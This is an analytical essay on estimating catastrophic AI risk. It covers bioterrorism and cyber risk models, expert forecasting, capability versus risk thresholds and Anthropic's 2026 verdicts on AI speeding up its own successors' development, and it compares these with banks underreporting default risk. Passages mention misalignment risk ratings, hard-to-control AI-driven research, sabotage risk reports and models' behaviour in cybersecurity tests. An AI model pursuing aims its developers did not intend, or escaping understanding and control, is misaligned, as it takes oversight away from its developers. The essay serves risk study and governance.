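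Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which SaferAI also uses, as a basis for cyber risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable showing how its probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model writes phishing emails as well as an expert. Employees fall for 10% of expert emails and 4% of ordinary ones, so the expected success rate is 6.4%. The model then passes a test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and others 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is expert-level rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 75%, and the expected success rate rises to 8.5%. The probabilities for every later step in the network are updated in the same way.

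A network can also combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary sample. If an expert's 5% counts as 1 success in 20 emails, and 6 of 80 real test emails succeed, the new estimate is (1 + 6)/(20 + 80) = 7%. This works well for phishing, which Jackson and colleagues use as their case study, because phishing is common. If nobody has observed a step, the estimate remains the expert's opinion.

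### From laboratory skills to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one to five people start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The AI scenario assumes that a trial finds AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judges AI's attack plans satisfactory. Where two figures appear below, the second is for the AI scenario.

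| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Could avoid being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.006, 0.012 | 0.002, 0.034 | 0.0005, 0.010 |

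Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. Multiplying the central figures gives a yearly risk of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.0% from Righetti's simulations. Part of the increase comes from assuming that science graduates and other people would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI could help. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%.

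The AI scenario has a median estimate of 1.0% and a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. A lognormal distribution with that median and a range that wide has an average of about 2.6%, which is the figure to use when weighing the cost of safeguards.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. For some quantities, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The group's range widened along the chain, from a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people to 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

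The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a larger survey from 2025. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the experts' medians:

| Condition | Probability in 2028 |
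|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include protecting AI models against jailbreaks and legally requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds, based on these medians.

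Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists must put the chance of a match at 20% or less, since 20% × 1.5% is 0.3%. If the experts were wrong only about timing, they should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% when they learned of the result.

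The Institute's next survey suggests that forecasters did not think this way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, from 77 forecasters who answered after o3 had matched the virologists. The participants and the wording were different, so this isn't a strict contradiction. But forecasters may have decided that the test meant less once AI had passed it. If so, forecasters would no longer support the reasoning of a developer that had planned, because of the 1.5% estimate, to add safeguards when AI passed the test.

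### Checking experts' probabilities

A single outcome is a very weak check on a small probability. If no epidemic starts in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will look equally good. Even much larger probabilities are hard to check one at a time. In 2005, experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2%, CBS News reported. No attack happened, but this was 71% likely even if the experts were right, and would have been only 1.4 times as likely if the true chance of an attack was 1%.

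A survey's estimate also depends on how its answers are combined. According to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), CBS News reported a 16.4% probability of a nuclear attack within five years, while the median answer was 10%.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on other questions. Alongside the question of interest, each expert answers some whose answers the organisers know, such as a measurement from an unpublished study. For each one, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. With s for the observed share in each of these four bins, p for the expected share and N for the number of questions, the test statistic is

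2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The expert's calibration score is the p-value from a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions each. Nadia's answers fall into the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a statistic of 0.9 and a score of 0.83. Tomas's ranges are too narrow, and his answers fall into the bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, which gives a statistic of 15 and a score of 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so an expert can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. Even if Tomas's ranges are twice as informative as Nadia's, he gets less than 1% of the combined weight. SaferAI gave its experts calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally.

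Cooke's method can identify overconfident experts, but it can't verify a probability of 0.3%. Asking an expert for 90% ranges on ten questions reveals almost nothing about how well they estimate probabilities that small. Organisers would need thousands of questions to check that. Even then, an expert who did well on questions about laboratory work might still know little about terrorists' intentions.

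Another option is to score forecasts of an intermediate step. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models, including some models without biological safeguards. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

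| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results are consistent with 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. With those counts, a 95% interval for the effect of AI would run from about −9 to +6 percentage points, and even the top of that range is well below the 15-point difference between the forecasters' medians. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate. Experts had expected AI to take longer to pass a written virology test than it did, and they now overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. If a risk model includes both steps, these errors partly cancel out, so the final estimate can be reasonable even when the estimates for both steps are bad.

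When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be sensible, because the trial gave no information about the other steps, but for the same reason it couldn't settle much of the disagreement about the probability of an outbreak. In the original survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median of 0.18%, close to everyone else's.

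Agreement between the panels is somewhat reassuring. AI multiplies the risk by about seven in Righetti's estimate, six in the reviewers' and five in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, though these figures cover different events and AI capabilities. But the estimates are not independent, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's report, and the Institute had recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers to its survey. People who have read the same few case histories can also make the same mistakes.

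Lorenz and Fritz say that a good estimator must pass such checks, but that a bad one might pass too. They applied them to panels of AI models playing experts. Given other agents' results on three hacking benchmarks, panels using two leading models predicted the missing scores with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points and a correlation of at least 0.91 with the true scores. Yet the panellists' stated ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. The panels were good at ordering the agents and much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also far easier than estimating how often criminals will succeed.

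Disagreement can be useful when people have to give reasons. Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap between the estimates of an AI panel and SaferAI's experts to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed when they clarified it. SaferAI also tested a human reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, and the reviewer objected to all three. Checks like these catch misunderstandings and carelessly chosen numbers, but they miss mistakes that everyone shares.

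### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

Given these problems, developers could reasonably doubt whether to use a probability of harm at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), argue that risk thresholds are a more principled basis for decisions than capability thresholds, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable for developers to apply them directly. They recommend that developers use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

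Suppose, for example, that a government accepts at most 0.5 percentage points of additional epidemic risk per year. By Righetti's figures, if AI changed only the share of science graduates able to make a virus, the added risk would reach that limit when the share rose from 1% to 17%. If AI also made those graduates twice as likely to try, the risk would reach the limit when the share rose to 8.5%. A developer could adopt the lower figure as its capability threshold and test for it in a trial. The threshold would still be uncertain, because Righetti's range for the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic is 10% to 40%. A 10% chance would put the threshold at 16.5%, and a 40% chance would put it at 4.5%.

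The Frontier Model Forum favours capability thresholds because they are easier to measure. It also points out that a risk limit involves value judgements that many parties should discuss. It accepts that a capability threshold can miss how people will use a system after release, and sees promise in a third approach, which Meta has adopted. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable a way to bring it about.

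Critics reply that a developer without a stated limit can relax its standards unnoticed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most of the reviewers work at SaferAI, and the criteria follow SaferAI's own framework, so companies with a different approach were bound to score badly. But even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. This suggests both that the methods are immature across the industry and that some companies are reluctant to use them.

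Jackson and colleagues also object that a yes-or-no capability threshold treats a model just below it as safe. A developer still has to make a yes-or-no decision about release, whichever kind of threshold it uses. But if it publishes the chain of assumptions behind a capability threshold, outsiders can argue for moving the threshold when a trial contradicts one of those assumptions.

### How banks treat expert ratings

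Banks also rely on judgement when they have few defaults, for instance in loans to build power stations or toll roads. Analysts can often say which project is riskier, but they have much less basis for choosing between a PD of 0.5% and one of 1%. Under the Basel rules, a bank that can't meet the requirements for estimating PDs on such loans sorts them into categories from "strong" to "weak", and the rules fix the capital for each. This lets supervisors use the bank's ranking without relying on its probabilities. For most of these loans, the bank holds $5.60 of capital per $100 lent in the strong category and $20 in the weak one.

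A capability threshold works similarly, because the developer places a model in a category and the framework specifies which safeguards it needs. But bank regulators can compare their capital charges with records of loan losses, while AI developers have no such record for their safeguards.

Banks can also keep the analysts' ratios and correct the average, using default rates on similar loans elsewhere. AI developers can do something like this for steps that a trial can measure. After Active Site's results, for example, they could lower their estimates of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory. They have no comparable figure for how many people would attempt an attack, so any error in that estimate would remain in the final probability.

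## How developers applied their thresholds in 2025 and 2026

During 2026, Anthropic published several verdicts on its threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to catch AI systems that speed up the development of their own successors. METR reviewed most of these verdicts, which together give an unusually full record of how a developer applies a capability threshold. In its filings to investors, Anthropic warns that as it relies more on its Claude models to develop their successors, people may find parts of the process hard to understand and control.

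### What counts as a doubling

Either a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or a doubling in the pace of progress would meet the threshold. The dispute in 2026 was about the doubling, and nobody seriously argued that a model could replace the whole staff.

Anthropic's policy measures progress in multiples. In its example, the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would produce 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. At r times the normal pace, yearly growth is 9^r-fold, so a pace of 1.5 gives 27-fold growth.

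Zinner quotes the policy's warning that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's pace had increased by a factor of about two. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

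Whether the pace has doubled also depends on the baseline, so two people who agree on every measurement could disagree about it. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, the other 20% of the increase would have taken it to 1.2 without AI, and the actual pace would be only 1.67 times that.

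Even a clear doubling is not enough, because the policy also requires that automation explain much of it. Deciding whether it does takes a judgement about causes, and whether the trend points to still faster progress is a forecast.

### From a staff survey to a securities filing

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. This finding rested mainly on the judgement of 16 staff members in a survey, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

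If the other 15 people had all answered "no" independently, the 95% upper bound on the share of staff who would answer "yes" would still be 18%. A larger survey would lower that bound, but it would only give a more precise measure of staff opinion, which is different from the probability that a model can automate research.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

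By June, testing could show that a new model was better than an old one but not how good it was. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the new model's ability, and a developer needs that limit to show that a model is below a threshold. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

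Anthropic had the same difficulty in its August Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July. According to a blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The post treats that rating as unchanged, but METR had described the February rating as "very low". Anthropic had also updated the threshold between the two reports, so the February and August ratings are not strictly comparable.

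With its tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on indicators of how fast its research was moving. It said publicly that these pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

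In early September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends, and cited METR's findings as consistent with this. But the two assessments shared much of their evidence because METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

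From August to late October, Anthropic gave METR much better access than before, including internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR used this access to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table gives METR's estimates, as Brinsa reports them, and converts each into the terms of the policy's example.

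| METR's estimate for October 2026 | Pace compared with before | Growth per year if it used to be ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Its confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 | 81-fold |
| Values that would not have surprised the team | 1.3 or 3 | 17-fold or 729-fold |

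The first three rows are measurements, and the last two are judgements that also draw on evidence METR could not publish. A factor of two is close to the middle of the confidence interval, so the odds that the pace had doubled are roughly even based on the benchmark scores alone. METR also warned that Anthropic had gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

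The estimates for July were even less certain. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A probability of 20% would fit both statements, and so would 45%. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading of the assessment and the policy, thought the models appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

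In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had ranked the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but judged it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It makes sense for the policy to allow such a forecast, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic's filings contain some evidence of this delay. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

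But outsiders can't check the forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. The legal risk of selling shares may also have affected Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a risk, so it has more reason to make that declaration early when writing a prospectus than when writing a product document.

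The declaration has consequences because Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, doing more ambitious security research, and regularly checking its models' alignment. In November, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

### Risk levels in words

Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This rating covers harm from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The September system card attributes the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low".

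Greater uncertainty can justify raising a rating, depending on what the rating describes. Suppose a committee's middle estimate of a risk is 0.01%, and it is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten. If its uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, its average estimate is about 0.027%. If it widens the range to a factor of 100, the middle estimate stays at 0.01%, but the average rises to 0.5%, about 19 times as high. The committee should then raise its rating only if the rating is based on the average, but readers can't tell from a verbal rating which estimate it is based on.

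Anthropic also ranks models within a single level. It called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". These descriptions show that Mythos Preview is the riskier model, but not whether it is 10% or 10 times riskier, or how close it is to the next level.

The August report's argument about misalignment has eight main claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide, describes this part of the report as more formal than those on automated research and weapons. The argument works like a risk model's chain of probabilities, but uses words instead of numbers. One claim is that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The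 risk from this source is the chance of the misalignment multiplied by the chance that the mitigation fails.

The words allow a wide range of answers. Four lines of evidence support "very unlikely". Two of them make hidden misalignment "unlikely" on their own, and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that someone who started at 50% would move to 20% after seeing evidence of the first kind, and to 40% after evidence of the second kind. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

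1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36, or a probability of 2.7%

But if the four lines of evidence all depend on the same assumption, such as that tests would reveal a badly misaligned model, the probability could be as high as 20%. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance of mitigation, the risk of catastrophe from this source is between 1.1% and 8%. Anthropic probably has much lower figures in mind, since few people would call an 8% chance of catastrophe "low". But readers can't tell from the wording how much lower, or how far Anthropic thinks its lines of evidence overlap.

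A fact that a risk rating depends on can turn out to be wrong, even though neither a year without a catastrophe nor a single catastrophe would prove a rating of "low" wrong. Anthropic discovered such an error in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's filters for dangerous biological requests had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to a less favourable one. The February rating had been too optimistic about the safeguards, and Anthropic could establish this without anyone building a weapon. The exchanges can't be counted as 133 million tests of the danger, though, because few contractors would have been trying to cause harm.

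A reviewer can also find that a rating doesn't follow from the argument for it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the logic but had to trust Anthropic's account of its training and monitoring. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

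A reviewer can do much more with a number than with a word like "low", as METR's November review of the section on automated research shows. Anthropic had publicly claimed a factor of less than two, and METR could reply that the private figures implied 1.97. Both statements are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might imagine a factor of 1.2. A reviewer could not expose a similar gap in "low", because no figure is attached to it.

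### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Developers have often added safeguards without deciding whether a model was over a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model was over the threshold for these measures, but it could not clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI followed the same pattern in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

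Anthropic made this approach a standing rule for sabotage risk. It promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and each report would meet the standard its policy required for models above the threshold. It did this to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

A developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger treats the model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. With little data, even a harmless model tends to fail that standard. The burden of proof is reversed for a bank's default probabilities, which are accepted unless the data are strong enough to reject them, so a bad estimate tends to pass when there is little data.

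Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it raises novices' rate of success at a laboratory task from 10% to 20%, and a harmless model leaves it at 10%. A developer runs a trial with a control group and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it presumes the model harmless, it adds safeguards only when the trial shows a significant improvement. If it presumes the model dangerous, it leaves them out only when the trial rules out a ten-point improvement. These are the approximate error rates:

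| Novices in each group | Presumed harmless: a dangerous model gets no safeguards | Presumed dangerous: a harmless model gets them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 49% |
| 100 | 36% | 24% |
| 200 | 12% | 5% |

Under the presumption of danger, a dangerous model passes only about 5% of the time, whatever the size of the trial. The drawback is false alarms, which affect almost half of all harmless models in a small trial. The developer can reduce them by running larger trials, so it has a reason to collect better evidence. Under the presumption of harmlessness, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards does best by running a small trial or none.

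Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on the costs. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $10 million and a catastrophe $10 billion. If a model over the threshold would be as risky as Cedar, with a 2% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, its expected loss is $200 million, and safeguards are worthwhile once the chance that the model is over the threshold reaches 5%. If it would be only as risky as Birch, at 0.2%, that chance must exceed 50%. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard in the first case and much too strict in the second.

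According to the September system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, and it expects the filters to block some harmless requests as a result. If one request in 100,000 were malicious, a filter that stopped 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones would stop more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Anthropic adjusted the filters to produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at its launch, but they still trigger more easily than those on Claude Opus 5.

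Active Site's trial of AI models from mid-2025 found no improvement in novices' laboratory work, which suggests that the developers' decisions that year may have been false alarms. But the trial was too small to rule out an improvement of about six percentage points, and it didn't test whether AI helped people plan an attack. The developers also didn't have its results when they decided. They had seen a series of models do better and better on written biology tests, and one had recently matched a top team of virologists. With Astra, OpenAI settled the question of a false alarm within weeks, when it concluded that the model was over the threshold.

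Another weakness of "cannot rule out" as a statement of probability is that it is true of almost any model if the standard of proof is high enough. A developer that applied it strictly would have to restrict almost every model, so in practice it must choose how small a chance to ignore.

### Why developers avoid numbers and fixed tests

Developers have some good reasons for relying on judgement. Fixed tests soon become too easy. Anthropic's best tests of research ability saturated within months, and METR, which specialises in writing such tests, could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. A company that had promised to act at a certain score would have had to keep changing the test or restrict models over a score that no longer meant much. Anthropic had already dropped its sixfold scaling buffer because it could not justify the figure.

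Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

METR had already warned in its assessment that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also thought Anthropic would have told readers more in August if it had called the acceleration roughly two instead of less than two. Anthropic had a central estimate and kept it private, which weakens the argument that the matter was too uncertain for a number.

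In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the reports for revealing a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but complains that the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions and has changed the definitions of its thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher about the verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where the section on automated research is headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". That accusation goes too far, given that Anthropic called its own assessment uncertain and a day later declared the same threshold met on the basis of expected future models. The complaint about definitions is stronger, because changing them can make a developer's verdicts impossible to compare, even if there were good reasons for every change.

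Secrecy is a better argument for withholding evidence than for withholding a probability. A competitor could learn a lot from Anthropic's training data, but very little from a sentence such as "we think there is a 40% chance that we had crossed the threshold by 15 July". Anthropic could have based that figure on the same judgement that produced "less than a factor of 2", without running a new test.

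The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a numerical forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate of a doubled pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, implies a factor of about 1.67, so the forecast was probably too low. A forecast of a "modest" speedup could not have been checked against METR's estimate in this way.

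## What happened when bank regulators relied on banks' own estimates

The Basel rules let banks use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default (PD). This gave banks a reason to underestimate risk, because a bank with lower PDs can lend more with the same capital. An AI developer has a similar reason to underestimate a model's capabilities, because a model below a capability threshold needs fewer safeguards. Supervisors relied on validation to keep the banks' estimates accurate, and researchers have since checked how well that worked.

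### When the estimates began to count

Germany adopted the new rules in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the results using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use their own models. These banks switched one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve each set of models first. For several years, a bank could therefore have some loans whose PDs determined its capital and others whose PDs had no effect on it.

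| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Average PD | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD determines capital | 1.76% | 2.59% | 8.8% |
| PD has no effect on capital | 2.62% | 2.17% | 7.9% |

Loans whose PDs determined capital requirements had about 1.5 times as many defaults as the banks had predicted, while other loans had slightly fewer than predicted. The two groups contain different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year, and found that PDs were 22% to 29% lower on loans where the PD affected capital requirements.

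Supervisors had first approved the models with the most data. These models' estimates were too low, but they were slightly better at ranking defaulters as riskier than other borrowers than the models still awaiting approval were. A validator who looked only at the AUC would therefore have preferred the models with the low estimates.

Behn and colleagues sorted the loans whose PDs determined capital into four equal groups, from the lowest PDs to the highest:

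| PD the bank reported | Actual defaults as a multiple of the forecast | Capital per €100 at the reported PD | Capital per €100 at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks' estimates ranked the groups correctly, but they were too low in every group and the ratios between groups were wrong. The errors were largest where they saved the most capital, because under the Basel formula a small cut in a low PD reduces required capital more than the same cut in a high one. With actual default rates in place of PDs, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

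Some of this pattern would appear even if banks estimated honestly. If PDs contain random errors, the group with the lowest PDs will include many borrowers whose risk the bank underestimated by chance. The group with the highest PDs should likewise include many whose risk it overestimated, yet defaults exceeded the forecast there too.

The recession is another possible explanation. In 2008, borrowers whose PDs determined capital requirements defaulted twice as often as forecast, but by 2010 they defaulted only about 1.2 times as often. But the recession also affected the banks' other borrowers, and the banks' forecasts for them were much closer. The difference in error between the two groups was 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and still 1.0 in 2012.

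The problem was mostly in new loans. The banks don't seem to have lowered the PDs of existing loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable information out of their ratings when it was a matter of judgement, such as doubts about a firm's managers.

A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks assess a firm and the most optimistic one offers the cheapest loan, banks will tend to lend to firms whose risk they have underestimated, even if their models are right on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans to which they gave lower PDs, which suggests they knew more about the risk than they reported. AI developers could suffer the winner's curse too, since the company with the lowest estimate of a danger is likely to be the first to release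 a model that poses it.

Supervisors had approved all these models. They had to check hundreds of them one at a time, so each of their tests covered fewer defaults than Behn and colleagues had. They also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

### The same borrower at different banks

When several banks share a large loan, each one estimates the same borrower's probability of default (PD). In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared such estimates from 15 banks for 7,569 borrowers in the US register of shared loans. Banks with less capital reported lower PDs. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by a percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement for a typical loan by a third.

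When Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as less cautious managers at those with little capital, they still found that a bank's estimates tended to be lower when its own capital was lower. The relationship was stronger for loans to private companies, where outsiders have less information to challenge an estimate. In Germany, Behn and colleagues also found the largest underestimates at the banks with the least capital, and no underestimation on average at those with the most.

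The banks with little capital probably also ranked borrowers less well. Their PDs explained less of the variation in loan interest rates, which suggests that the PDs contained less information. But Plosser and Santos compared banks' PDs with each other, not with actual defaults, so their results can't show which bank's PDs were most accurate.

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found large differences between the PDs that nine American banks assigned to the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. When a bank's PDs are higher than its rivals' for some borrowers and lower for others, the banks probably disagree about which borrowers are riskier, as well as about how likely they are to default.

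The Basel Committee got a more reassuring result on ranking in 2013, when 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on the order, though a list that includes governments as well as companies may be easier to rank than one of only corporate loans. But some banks gave higher probabilities of default than others. For the most extreme banks, the differences in risk estimates were large enough to move a capital ratio of 10% by about two percentage points in either direction.

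That exercise had no defaults to check the estimates against. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, from 2016, covered 35 banks' loans to households and small firms, which default more often. The estimated probabilities of default matched actual default rates reasonably well on average across the banks, but individual banks varied much more. The average is of little use to a supervisor, because one bank's excess capital doesn't cover another bank's losses.

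### Top-rated securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, regulators also relied on credit rating agencies to judge the risk of securities backed by mortgages. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after the others had lost everything. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) often combined lower slices from many of these pools and divided them into slices again.

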